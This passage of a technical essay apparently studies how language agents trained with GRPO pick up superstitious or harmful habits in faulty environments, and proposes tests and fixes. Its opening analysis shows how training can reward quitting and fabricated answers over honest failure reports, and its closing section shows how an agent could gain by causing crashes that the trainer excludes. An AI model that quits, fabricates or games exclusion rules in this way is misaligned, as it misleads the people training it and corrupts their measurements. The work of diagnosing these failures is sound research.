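| Sound, 10% success | 0.09 | +0.045 | −0.5 |
| Impossible | −0.01 | −0.005 | −1 |

If the agent cannot tell solvable tasks from impossible ones, GRPO starts to favour quitting once about a third of the tasks are impossible. If the trainer only subtracted the mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, that threshold would be 98%.

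In the middle row, working earns more on average than quitting, but GRPO still favours quitting. All four working rollouts fail in 66% of groups, and in those groups normalisation magnifies the small length penalty. In this example, GRPO starts to favour quitting when the success rate falls below about 25%. Difficult tasks could therefore teach an agent to give up even when the environment has no faults, so the frequency of success matters as well as control over the outcome. The effect disappears if the trainer applies the length penalty only to successful rollouts. These figures come from a simplified model with two choices, and experiments would be needed to see whether real agents behave this way.

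Making up an answer becomes a better policy than honestly reporting failure if made-up answers occasionally pass. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of invented answers on an impossible task and gives no reward for an honest report of failure, with no length penalty. In a group of four invented answers and four honest reports, all eight rollouts fail 92% of the time, and the weights do not change. In the other 8% of cases, at least one invented answer passes, and the update favours inventing answers. No update favours honest reports, so inventing answers can become more common even though it rarely succeeds.

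A combination of the two could produce an agent that works hard until it sees an error and then quits. If errors in training usually mean that a sandbox is beyond repair, and longer rollouts reduce reward, the best policy in training is to stop at the first error. That policy would be bad for a user whose connection had failed for a moment. The behaviour that Li and colleagues observed may have arisen this way, but the agent would then have learned it because stopping early did increase its reward, so it would be neither superstition nor helplessness in the original sense.

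## What happens to the habits once the fault is repaired

Repairing an environment fault changes the agent's future rewards, but the habits it has learned stay in its weights until further training changes them. Whether they fade depends on what replaces the faulty reward. If reward stops altogether, psychologists expect the learned behaviour to decline, which they call extinction. Reward can also continue without depending on the behaviour, as when a pigeon that used to get food by pecking begins to receive it whether or not it pecks. A successful repair makes reward depend on good work, so it differs from both cases.

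The table applies each change to an established ritual, the repeated directory listing from earlier sections.

| Change | Chance of reward with the ritual | Chance without it | What happens in animals and people | Average push on the ritual under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops | 0% | 0% | Rituals decline, sometimes very slowly | None |
| Reward no longer depends on any action | 55% | 55% | Behaviour that used to earn the reward usually declines, but new rituals can appear | None |
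| Reward depends on good work | 55% | 55% | A useless action can persist beside a useful one | None, unless the ritual has a cost |

The ritual's contingency is zero in every row, so it alone cannot explain why an animal ever gives a ritual up. Effort is one likely reason, since a hungry pigeon that keeps hopping spends energy and has less time to search elsewhere. An animal can also compare the present with the past and notice that food has stopped coming. GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so when every rollout in a group fails, the ritual doesn't change. PPO's slower baseline adds noise for a while but doesn't, on average, weaken the ritual.

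### How long a ritual lasts without reward

Skinner recorded the extinction of one pigeon's habit of hopping from side to side, which had developed while food arrived once a minute. After he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it went 10 or 15 minutes with few hops or none. At the five or six repetitions per 15 seconds that he describes as typical of his birds, that many hops would take seven or eight hours. When food resumed, the hopping built up again quickly. The first delivery, after 20 minutes with little or no hopping, had a slight effect, and the second had a larger one.

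Part of the reason may be that most of the bird's hops had never brought food. Behaviour that earns reward only some of the time usually outlasts behaviour that earns it every time, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. A common explanation is that the end of an irregular reward is harder to notice. If reward follows an action with probability $q$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row when nothing has changed is

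$$(1-q)^n$$

The table shows how long a run of failures must be before its probability falls below 5%.

| Chance of reward before it stopped | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

This explains why partial reward leads to more persistence, but not why the pigeon persisted for so long. The bird usually began hopping 10 to 20 seconds after a meal, so at the typical rate it would have made about 16 hops per feeding. On that estimate, about 47 hops without food would have been unusual. Food had also come at regular intervals, so two minutes without any should have revealed the change. Another explanation is that partial reward teaches persistence directly, because the learner has often been rewarded for continuing after a failure. But under some other disruptions, such as feeding the animal beforehand, behaviour that was rewarded more often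 tends to persist better.

Neither explanation applies directly to a model's weights, because a policy-gradient update has no record of runs of failures. Both explanations are more relevant to a model whose prompt includes a record of its earlier attempts.

### Why extinguished behaviour returns

A habit that has disappeared may still return. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews evidence that extinction adds new learning and leaves the original learning in place. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food, and later that it doesn't, retains both lessons. Its surroundings and the time that has passed help determine which one it acts on. The later lesson seems to depend more on context, so the animal tends to act on the earlier one when conditions change.

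In spontaneous recovery, the behaviour returns after a delay. Bouton reports that when his laboratory tested animals some time after extinction, responses on the first trial could be as strong as at the end of the original training, though usually not on the second. In related experiments, a brief cue appeared at various times during extinction, and presenting it again just before the test reduced the recovery. The animals had therefore retained what they learned in extinction but needed a reminder to use it.

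In renewal, a change of place brings the behaviour back. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 rats to press a lever for food in one chamber. They then gave the rats four half-hour sessions in which pressing earned nothing. Half the rats had these sessions in the same chamber and half in another with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. Finally, they tested every rat in both chambers, still without food.

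| Where pressing stopped earning food | Where the rats then pressed more | Increase over the extinction chamber |
|---|---|---|
| A different chamber | The original training chamber | More than tenfold |
| The original training chamber | The other chamber | 67.2% |

All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where pressing had stopped earning food. The rats in the second row had never earned food by pressing in the chamber where their pressing increased, so leaving the place of extinction was enough to bring the pressing back. In a second experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave some rats 12 extinction sessions instead of four, and this kind of renewal was no weaker in those rats.

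In reinstatement, a behaviour that has stopped returns after the original outcome is presented on its own. In the typical experiment that Bouton describes, rats learn that a tone predicts a shock, then hear the tone without shocks until they stop reacting with fear. The experimenter later gives a few shocks without the tone. When the tone sounds again, often a day later, the rats react with fear again. In his experiments, this happened only if the extra shocks came in the place where he later tested the rats. Free reward can also revive an action that no longer produces reward. The return of hopping in Skinner's bird may be an example, although the new feedings could also have trained the hop again.

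Animals sometimes relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. By analogy, an agent might quickly relearn an old habit if the fault returns after a repair. But Bouton also describes cases in which relearning was slower than the original learning, especially after many extinction trials.

These experiments were on animals, but a simple calculation suggests that training language models could also produce some forms of renewal. Suppose a model works in several environments, and the logit for a ritual is the sum of a weight shared by all the environments and a weight specific to each one. The ritual starts at a probability of 5% in every environment. A fault in environment A then raises the ritual's logit there by 4, adding 2 to the shared weight and 2 to A's own weight. The developer then penalises the ritual only in environment B, until its probability there is back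 to 5%.

| Environment | After the fault in A | After the penalty in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 50% |
| B | 27% | 5% |
| C, new to the model | 27% | 12% |

A developer who checked only B would conclude that the ritual had gone. The order of the results matches animal evidence that renewal is stronger in the original training context than in a new one. However, the calculation does not reproduce the 67.2% increase in rats that had both training and extinction in one chamber. It predicts that if the developer penalised the ritual in A until it fell to 5% there, it would fall to 5% everywhere. Extinction in rats is more closely tied to its context than this simple calculation predicts, and experiments would be needed to show which pattern real language models follow.

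### Free reward as a treatment

Free reward can produce rituals in pigeons, but therapists also use it to reduce unwanted behaviour. In this treatment, called noncontingent reinforcement, they typically identify the outcome that maintains the behaviour and provide it for free, often on a timer. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a 1993 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues with three women with developmental disabilities, whose self-injury persisted because it brought them attention. The therapists gave attention at fixed times and withheld it after self-injury. All three women injured themselves less often.

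In a later meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, problem behaviour fell by an average of about 1.6 standard deviations with the treatment. The treatment can still reinforce the behaviour by accident, particularly when the behaviour is frequent. If a person injures themselves six times a minute at random moments, about 39% of free rewards will arrive within five seconds after an injury, compared with 8% at one injury a minute. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that such accidental reinforcement seems to be rare. In the known cases, its effect reversed quickly once therapists withheld any reward that was due within a few seconds of the behaviour.

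Much of the apparent conflict with Skinner comes from different starting points. His pigeons had no established way to obtain food in the cage, so free food could not make an existing habit less useful. For the women, self-injury already brought attention. When attention also came without it, attention depended less on self-injury, so they had less reason to injure themselves. Skinner also looked for any movement that became more frequent, whereas therapists usually count one chosen behaviour and a few others, so they could miss a harmless new ritual. Ingvarsson and Fernandez know of no applied study in which the treatment produced one.

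Skinner's explanation is still hard to reconcile with the evidence, even allowing for the different starting points. If food that closely follows an action is enough to strengthen it, free reward should often maintain behaviour that is already frequent. Several laboratories trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then gave the same food free at similar intervals. In many of these experiments, pecking declined, often almost to zero. In Rey and colleagues' study of nine college students, free reward temporarily increased a response in three, but the increase did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition.

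The amplification account fits both sets of results better. Free food prompts pigeons to make food-seeking movements, and free attention or treats may prompt people to do things that leave less time for the problem behaviour. In an experiment by Lomas and colleagues, three boys with developmental disabilities misbehaved to escape instructions. When they received a favourite food and brief praise every 15 seconds, they misbehaved less and complied more. Misbehaviour still earned them the same 20-second break, so extinction cannot explain the improvement.

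Reward given regardless of behavior would probably not have the same effect on a language model's habits. Pecking and self-injury take effort and compete with other activities, but an extra command doesn't lower the model's reward in training unless the trainer deducts for it, so a habit that no longer affects reward would become more or less frequent only by chance.

### Why a repair can leave a ritual in place

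Training in the repaired environment corrects habits that reduce success, though this can be slow, for example when a model has almost stopped using a helpful tool. It does not correct a harmless ritual, because rollouts that include the ritual succeed as often as those without it.

Random drift is also unlikely to remove a well-established ritual. Drift is very slow when a step's probability is close to 100%, and under GRPO, groups where every rollout succeeds cause no drift.

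A useless step that once earned misdirected reward, such as GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator, can persist after the reward is corrected. The step no longer affects expected reward, so training stops strengthening the habit, but it would weaken the habit only if the step lowered expected reward. Habits can also pass to later models through training data, which may be how GPT-5.5 came to mention goblins.

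The contingency becomes negative when the ritual lowers the reward. Suppose 90% of rollouts contain the ritual, every rollout succeeds, and a length penalty deducts 0.01 from the reward of each rollout with the ritual. The table shows how long the ritual would take to fall to 50% of rollouts in the two-action model, with groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Method | Average updates to fall from 90% to 50% |
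|---|---|
| No penalty | No average decline |
| Penalty, trainer subtracts the mean only | About 13,000 |
| Penalty, GRPO | About 65 |

GRPO is much faster because normalisation magnifies a small penalty when nothing else makes the rewards differ, as in the earlier examples. If 45% of rollouts failed for other reasons, GRPO would need a few thousand updates.

Real rollouts also differ in length for many reasons. In the set-up Zhang cites, with about 131,000 tokens per attempt, a stock phrase of 20 tokens would make up about 0.015% of the text. Other differences in length would nearly always hide the phrase's effect on length, so a length penalty is more likely to remove a long ritual than a short one. Some trainers also penalize departures from the original model. This would discourage a newly learned ritual of any length, but not one that the original model already had.

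These conclusions follow from the mathematics of the update. Researchers could test them directly by training a model in a faulty environment until rituals appear, repairing the environment, and tracking the rituals through further training with and without a length penalty.

### Adapting to a change within the prompt

A deployed model might still detect that a habit has stopped working and abandon it during a task, without any change to its weights. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested how well three models adapt to this kind of change. In each round of a 250-round game, the model chose between two planets, and either choice could win or lose it 100 gold coins. One planet usually paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the odds changed repeatedly, sometimes to 50% for both. The prompt included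 a warning that the odds could change and a list of every earlier choice and result. Each model played 200 games on each of two schedules, one that cycled through the odds in a fixed order and one that changed them at random.

After a win, all the models repeated their choice of planet more than 93% of the time, but they differed much more after losses. The table gives the results for the fixed schedule alongside human data from a similar task.

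| Participant | Switched planets after a loss | Average choices of the old planet after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 |
| Humans | 49.5% | 2.9 |

Staying with a planet after one loss can be sensible, because even the better planet loses 20% of the time. But DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly stayed too long, winning an average of only 84 of the 250 rounds when choosing at random would have won about 125. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 won 126 and 120, about what chance would give. These low scores were partly due to the rules, which changed the odds soon after a model had settled on the better planet.

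The random schedule appeared to make the models more rigid, yet they also won more often. The way Wang and colleagues measured persistence may explain some of this. On the random schedule, the planet that had better odds before a period of equal odds could have better odds again afterwards, and they counted a model that correctly stayed with it as persisting with an old choice. The odds also changed at least every 16 rounds, so DeepSeek-V3.2's average of 19.6 rounds must include some after a further change, when its old planet could have become the better one again.

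To find out why the models were slow to adapt, Wang and colleagues fitted a version of Q-learning with separate learning rates for wins and losses. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimate for a planet moved 42% of the way towards each win but only 2.6% of the way towards each loss. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were almost equal, at 25% and 26%. This suggests that it learned from losses but nearly always chose the planet with the higher estimate. That explanation depends partly on which version of Q-learning is fitted, because Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 37% for wins and 14% for losses in a version where each result also moved the other planet's estimate in the opposite direction.

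GPT-5.2 persisted after losses, whereas Li and colleagues saw GPT-5.1 quit early. The tasks were very different, and the planet game's prompt also included a warning that even the better choice would sometimes lose, which may have encouraged the models to discount losses.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the study provides no evidence about how long habits from training last. It suggests that some models are slow to abandon a choice even when their input includes a record of its failures. A harmless ritual would cause no failures, so there would be no such record.

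## Tests that tell a superstition from a strategy that works

Developers have to test directly for a harmless superstition, since neither further training nor a log of results will reveal it. They should test the environment first, because a faulty grader may be rewarding a habit that looks pointless.

### Replaying actions and regrading outputs

If a developer repeats the same actions in fresh sandboxes and the observations or the reward change, the environment must have caused the change. *NetForge RL* (2026), which describes a simulator for training cyber defence agents, applies a strict version of this test, using automated checks to confirm that the same random seed reproduces every observation and reward exactly.

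Few environments are this repeatable. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that in popular agent benchmarks, web pages change between runs and outside services give different responses. Developers can avoid some of this variation by recording the responses and playing them back. The training system in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* did this for web requests and used a fixed copy of the software packages its tasks needed.

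Regrading is easier because the developer repeats only the final step, but a few repeats miss most occasional errors. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* used three runs per task. If a test fails a correct solution 10% of the time at random, three runs will disagree only 27% of the time. Catching such a test 95% of the time would take 29 runs.

Repeats under identical conditions also miss errors that depend on the conditions. When Yan and colleagues regraded the known correct patches for SWE-bench Verified, they varied eight settings, including network access, memory, processor limits and time zone. Two values for each setting give 256 combinations, but they used only 16, chosen so that the effect of any one setting would not be confused with that of another setting or a pair of settings. Of the 15 patches whose verdicts changed with the conditions, 11 depended on network access and four on processor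 limits. Another two failed consistently because of problems with the task's image, and two were flaky.

Correct patches do not cover every case a grader may have to handle. Yan and colleagues also saw agents' patches that installed stand-in packages, and whether these passed depended on which user account ran the tests. Developers should therefore also regrade a sample of the agent's own work.

### Grading outputs with known answers

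Regrading cannot detect a grader that makes the same mistake every time. To catch that, a developer needs to grade outputs whose correct verdict is already known. The simplest are a known correct solution and the output of an agent that does nothing.

| Known solution | Do-nothing agent | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The grader can tell at least these two apart |
| Passes | Passes | Reward may not require any work |
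| Fails | Fails | Perhaps nothing the agent does can earn reward |
| Fails | Passes | Reward may favour doing nothing |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the second row. A benchmark counted an agent as successful even though the agent returned nothing and could not look up information or interpret ticket rules.

Before training, Yan and colleagues now require the known patch to pass twice and the empty patch to fail twice, which takes about four to eight minutes of sandbox time per task. The two tasks that accepted an empty patch had already appeared in earlier training. Stricter tests showed that about a fifth of the rewarded attempts on those tasks were wrong. In the rest, the agent had fixed the bug even though an empty patch would have passed.

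These checks would miss many of the overly narrow tests that OpenAI found in its audit, such as the one that required a particular function name. A known solution usually passes tests that people wrote with it in mind, even if those tests reject every other approach. Grading several independently written solutions would catch more of these narrow tests.

### Comparing faults across actions

Once the grader is sound, a developer can check whether faults affect some actions more than others. Suppose the agent used a search tool in 400 of 1,000 logged rollouts, and 60 of those 400 hit a fault and failed. None of the other 600 rollouts hit a fault.

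| | Rollouts | Hit a fault | Succeeded | Success rate, all rollouts | Success rate, fault-free rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 400 | 60 | 272 | 68% | 80% |
| Did not use it | 600 | 0 | 420 | 70% | 70% |

Over all rollouts, the tool appears slightly worse than the alternative. But among the 340 tool rollouts without a fault, 272 (80%) succeeded, so the tool appears 10 percentage points better.

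The fault counts are also easier to interpret than the raw success rates. The 2-point difference in success rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. But if faults occurred regardless of the tool used, only about 24 of the 60 should have involved this tool. A developer could therefore find this fault long before the reward data showed that training was favouring the worse method.

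Comparing fault-free rollouts is valid only if the agent did not cause the faults. Suppose the sandbox ran out of memory because the agent searched an entire project at once. Those failures would result from how the agent uses the tool, so leaving them out would make the tool look better than it is.

The faults must also be unrelated to how likely the rollout was to succeed. Suppose half of the tool rollouts are on easy tasks and succeed 95% of the time, and half are on hard tasks and succeed 65% of the time. The tool's true success rate is 80%. If all 60 faults occur on hard tasks, the remaining rollouts will overrepresent easy tasks, and their success rate will be about 83%.

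Replay can help with both problems. The developer repeats the actions from each of the 60 rollouts in a fresh sandbox. If the crash happens again after the same command, the command probably caused it. Otherwise, the agent can continue from that point, and the developer can count the new result instead of the voided one.

The table includes only the faults that someone has noticed. Yan and colleagues look for hidden ones with a small program that compares a sandbox's actual settings with the intended ones. In 116 of 7,514 readings, it found a mismatch between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory. No team appears to have published a table of faults by action for a training run, so this test remains a proposal.

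### Removing a ritual and requiring an avoided action

A researcher cannot tell from a log whether a step helps, because the agent chose when to take it. To test a suspected ritual, the researcher can block it in a random half of the rollouts and compare success rates between the halves. To test an action the agent avoids, the researcher can require it in a random half. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so the difference in success rates estimates the effect of blocking or requiring the action.

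Showing that a step has no effect takes a lot of data. If the success rate is about 55%, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points (with 95% confidence) takes about 760 rollouts with the step and 760 without it. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 4,750 of each.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* describes the closest existing test on language agents. The system selects up to four steps in a coding rollout and restores the sandbox to its state just before each one. The agent then takes a different action and continues to the end. Subtracting the new rollout's reward from the original's gives an estimate of what the original action contributed. Both rollouts share the same earlier steps, so luck in those steps affects both.

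The system uses these differences as advantages in training. Agents trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for agents trained for the same time with ordinary GRPO. This suggests that the differences contain information about which steps matter, although the researchers did not use them to look for superstitions.

The method would probably miss the strongest habits. It skips steps where the model gives one action nearly all the probability, which would include a ritual that appears 99% of the time. It also samples the alternatives from the model's own policy, so it would rarely try a tool that the model uses 1% of the time. To test such habits, a researcher has to force the model to take other actions.

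A drop in success after a ritual is blocked does not prove that the ritual was useful, because forcing an agent into unfamiliar behaviour can itself lower performance. In the experiments described earlier, Llama did worse when it had to start its answers by promising to use Python, and the loan model did worse when it had to answer without reasoning first. Even among the 20,000 alternatives that agents chose for themselves in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 12% were immediately invalid.

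One way to check whether the disruption itself lowers success is to add a comparison group with an equally unfamiliar change that should not matter, such as blocking a different redundant command. If both changes lower success by 5 points, the disruption is probably responsible. Another way is to let the model practise under the restriction in an environment that works correctly before measuring its success. This shows whether a model can succeed without the step, but not whether the original model relied on it.

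Researchers should run these tests in both the training environment and a sound one, because comparing the results helps distinguish superstition from misdirected reward.

| Habit | Effect of the action on reward in training | Effect in a sound environment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a step | None | None | Superstition, or a habit the model already had |
| Repeats a step | Raises it | None | Misdirected reward |
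| Avoids a tool | Lowers it | Raises it | Adaptation to a fault that affects the tool |
| Avoids a tool | Raises it | Raises it | Superstition, or a tool the model never learned to use |

Testing a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would show whether the model already had the habit. *Spurious Tool Use* compares prompts with and without a cue, which shows what triggers an action but not whether the action helps.

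### Adding free rewards

Removing a habit or forcing its use shows whether it is useful now, and animal experiments suggest ways to find out whether contingency produced it. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water and then weakened the contingency. Earlier researchers had found this difficult because a rat's rate of pressing could change how often a free reward happened to follow a press. Hammond avoided this by setting one probability of reward for each second with a press and another for each second without one.

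All the rats began with a strong positive contingency between pressing and getting water. Hammond then moved them to a weaker, zero or negative contingency, and they pressed less. At zero contingency, a press was as likely to bring water as before, but water was now equally likely without a press. Because presses were still followed by water, the decline could not be extinction.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a modern version in which a rat has a 5% chance of reward in each second that it presses a lever. If it presses in half of the seconds in a 20-minute session, it will earn about 30 rewards. When the experimenters add free rewards at the same rate in the seconds without a press, it receives about 60 in total, and would receive as many if it stopped pressing. The experimenters used two levers, each with its own kind of pellet. They gave only one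 kind for free, but did so during sessions with either lever, so free food alone could not explain a difference in pressing between the levers.

A similar test could show whether a language model learned a habit because of its contingency. In the earlier example, running a project's tests raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%. A trainer could leave the rewards unchanged in one set of runs and, in another, also reward a random half of the failed rollouts that did not run the tests. This would raise the chance of reward without running the tests to 70%. The contingency would then be zero, although reward would follow the tests as often as before. If running the tests became more common in both sets, contingency could not explain the increase in the second.

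The trainer should start the experiment before the habit is well established, because training does not tend, on average, to remove a habit that doesn't reduce reward. No one appears to have tried this on a language agent.

Asking the model whether a step helps cannot replace such experiments, because behaviour can differ from stated beliefs. It did in the patients Vaghi and colleagues tested with Hammond's second-by-second design.

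### Shuffling rewards

*Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* (Rescorla, 1967) addressed a related problem in experiments where a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as a shock. Hearing tones and receiving shocks can each change an animal's behaviour, even if the animal learns nothing about the connection between them. To allow for this, researchers often gave a comparison group tones and shocks that never came close together. Rescorla objected that this made the contingency between tone and shock negative rather than zero, so the animals could learn that the tone means no shock is coming.

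Rescorla proposed a "truly random" control, in which tones and shocks occur independently and sometimes coincide by chance. Any change in the animals' behaviour under this control is the baseline for measuring the effect of contingency. Similarly, when training a language model, penalising every rollout that contains a suspected ritual would teach the model to avoid the ritual, so it would not provide a neutral comparison.

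Rescorla tested whether the chance pairings could themselves cause learning, using dogs that had learned to postpone shocks. One group then received tones and shocks at random. The other received only shocks that fell within 30 seconds after a tone, so it had at least as many pairings but a positive contingency. When the tone later sounded during the avoidance task, the second group responded faster, while the first group changed little. Pairings alone were therefore not enough, at least in that experiment. Later studies found that random presentations can sometimes produce learning, which makes them less suitable as a neutral control, but researchers studying superstition want to measure this effect.

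Rescorla noted that the yoked control serves the same purpose when an animal's actions earn the reward. The yoked experiment proposed earlier for language agents applies both ideas by shuffling rewards within each group of rollouts. Any habit that developed under shuffled rewards would have to come from random drift, clipping or the model's existing tendencies, because shuffling removes the contingency between actions and rewards.

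Rewards should be shuffled only among rollouts of the same task. Shuffling across tasks would put successes into groups where every rollout had failed, and those groups would begin to change the model. If an agent trained on its own shuffled rewards got worse later in training, more of its groups would fail completely. Shuffling identical rewards has no effect, so the agent would then undergo less random drift than one in ordinary training. The trainer can avoid this problem by using a normally trained partner's rewards, as in the yoked experiment.

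If a habit appears in ordinary runs but not in shuffled ones, the link between actions and reward probably helped produce it. That does not show the habit is useful, because the link could come from a fault in the environment. The researcher would still need to test the habit in an environment without the fault.

A single run of each kind would reveal little, because drift differs between runs. Even in ordinary training, six runs with the same set-up scored between 47.2% and 52.2% on the same held-out tasks in a comparison by Yan and colleagues. The frequency of a useless step could vary much more, because the reward doesn't push it toward any particular value.

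Suppose a researcher trains three agents with ordinary rewards and three with shuffled rewards. If shuffling doesn't change how often agents use a step, all three ordinary agents will still use it more than all three shuffled agents by chance in 1 of every 20 experiments. A researcher who examines 20 steps should therefore expect about one false alarm. With five agents of each kind, the chance falls to 1 in 252 for each step, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.08. For language agents, this test is still only a proposal.

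### Locating the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails, developers may want to find the step responsible before deciding what to test. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this search for systems in which several language-model agents work together. It defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

To find the decisive error, Zhang and colleagues give another model the log, any error messages and the correct answer. This model proposes a small correction to the first action, and the system reruns everything after it. If the attempt still fails, the model corrects the second action instead, and so on until an attempt succeeds. They also create failures with a known cause by corrupting one action in a successful attempt. If the attempt then fails, they label that action as the decisive error.

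These two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. Zhang and colleagues used these failures to train an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the responsible agent and step from the log alone, then tested it on hand-labelled failures. The table compares it with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model from 2025. Neither model had access to the correct answer in this comparison.

| Source of the failures | Model | Correct agent | Correct step |
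|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed system | AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Hand-designed system | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| Automatically built systems | AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Automatically built systems | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% |

Both models usually identified the wrong step. The scores for the hand-designed system suggest that the test included only 58 logs, so the difference in correct steps there is one log. Newer models may do better, but a model's reading of a log should be used only to decide where to look.

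Rerunning the attempt provides stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Suppose that retrying from any step succeeds 30% of the time by luck. Even if every correction were useless, the search would stop within the first three steps about 66% of the time and wrongly label an action as the decisive error. The problem would be worse if a temporary environment fault, such as a random crash, caused the original failure. The first rerun might succeed because the crash did not happen again, and the search would select the first action as the error.

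A developer could check whether a correction matters by rerunning the attempt several times from the same step without it. If the uncorrected reruns succeed about as often as the corrected ones, the correction made no difference. If no correction at any step leads to success, the task may be broken, although the attempt could also contain two errors that both need fixing. This search for corrections cannot find a harmless ritual, because correcting one would not turn a failure into a success.

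## Ways to prevent and undo superstitious policies

If a trainer knows that the environment caused a failure, it can exclude that rollout from the update. In the earlier example, where server faults void 15% of the rollouts that use a search tool, this would raise the tool's success rate in training from 68% back to 80%, which is again higher than the rate for reading files one by one. But exclusion doesn't help with faults that nobody detects or habits that the model has already learned.

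### Excluding faulty rollouts

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure, for iCoder-27B, a model that designs digital circuits and writes programs for graphics processors. Its graders mark each attempt as pass, fail or unjudged. A failure can be marked unjudged only if its cause is on a closed list of infrastructure errors, and any other failure counts against the model. In one such error, a test program tried to open a missing input file before testing the model's design.

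The system retries after a listed error. If there is still no verdict, the rollout receives a marker value of −1, which lies outside the range of real rewards. The trainer then masks the rollout, which means that it computes advantages from the judged rollouts alone:

$$A_i = v_i\,\frac{r_i - m_v}{s_v}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 for a judged rollout and 0 for an unjudged one, and $m_v$ and $s_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the judged rewards. The trainer also divides the total loss by the number of judged rollouts. A group with fewer than two judged rollouts does not change the model.

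The table compares ways of handling two server crashes in a hypothetical group of eight that also contains three passes and three genuine failures.

| Treatment of the two crashes | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a genuine failure | Advantage of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Treat −1 as an ordinary reward | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Give them the average of the other six | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
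| Score them 0, then drop them from the update | +1.29 | −0.77 | None |
| Drop them before computing advantages | +1.00 | −1.00 | None |

Giving crashed rollouts the average reward shrinks the standard deviation and so exaggerates the other advantages, as Yang, Lyu and colleagues point out. In the fourth row, the remaining advantages add up to +1.55 instead of zero, so on balance the update would reinforce whatever the judged rollouts had in common, including any ritual. *Explore More, Drift Less* also drops faulty rollouts before computing advantages, so that the false failures don't distort the group's average.

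Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, apply a similar rule to agents that work through OpenClaw and Claude Code, two programs that connect a model to its tools. If a rollout has an explicit sandbox failure, such as a sandbox that doesn't start, they exclude it from both the advantage calculation and the update. They also fixed a fault in which the software tried to interpret a tool call before the model had finished writing it, which could cut off a correct call.

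None of these teams measured the effect of exclusion by itself. iCoder's average pass rate on six sets of tests rose from 45.8% to 54.3% during reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues' larger model gained 10 to 15 points on their main benchmark, but neither team trained a comparison model without exclusion.

*Explore More, Drift Less* offers the strongest hint that environment reliability matters. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, success levelled off near 47% while the server was silently corrupting environments. Comparable runs reached 73–74% after the team stabilised the server. The improvement reflects both repairs and the exclusion of some rollouts, and the team acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. It didn't log how many rollouts it excluded or retrain with them scored as failures, which would have helped to show how much the exclusions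 mattered.

### When a crash beats a failure

Excluding crashed rollouts creates a new problem if the agent can cause the crashes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 rollouts and turns 25 of its 50 failures into crashes that the trainer drops. It now appears to succeed in 50 of 75 rollouts, or 67%, although it solves no more tasks than before.

Training can favour crashing if crashed rollouts are dropped. Let $m$ be the success rate among the judged rollouts, and let $q$ be the agent's chance of success partway through a rollout. Before division by the standard deviation, finishing the task gives an average advantage of $q - m$. Crashing gives an advantage of zero, which is better whenever $q < m$. For example, if $m$ is 67%, an agent with a 60% chance of success would do better to crash. Crashing when $q < m$ also raises $m$, which makes crashing the better option in even more situations.

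The agent wouldn't need to plan this. If rollouts that were going badly tended to use a lot of memory, some would crash and avoid the penalty for failure, and training would gradually favour using more memory. This habit would not be a superstition, because crashing would improve the agent's advantage. None of these papers reports a model that learned to do this.

To avoid the problem, the trainer has to determine whether the agent caused each crash. *Explore More, Drift Less* scores a rollout as a failure if the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory. It excludes the rollout only if the server reports that the fault was on its side, for example because another rollout on the same machine exhausted the memory. The paper calls this a heuristic, since no exact method is known for an agent that can run any code inside the environment. In iCoder's system, only reports from a trusted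 control channel, not the model's own output, can mark a rollout as unjudged.

Timeouts are especially hard to attribute because a slow machine and an endless loop can look identical. Replaying the actions in a fresh sandbox would often reveal the cause. Replaying only a sample would leave the agent some incentive to crash deliberately. If a team checks 20% of crashes and scores the agent-caused ones as failures, the average penalty for a deliberate crash is still only a fifth of the penalty for an ordinary failure.

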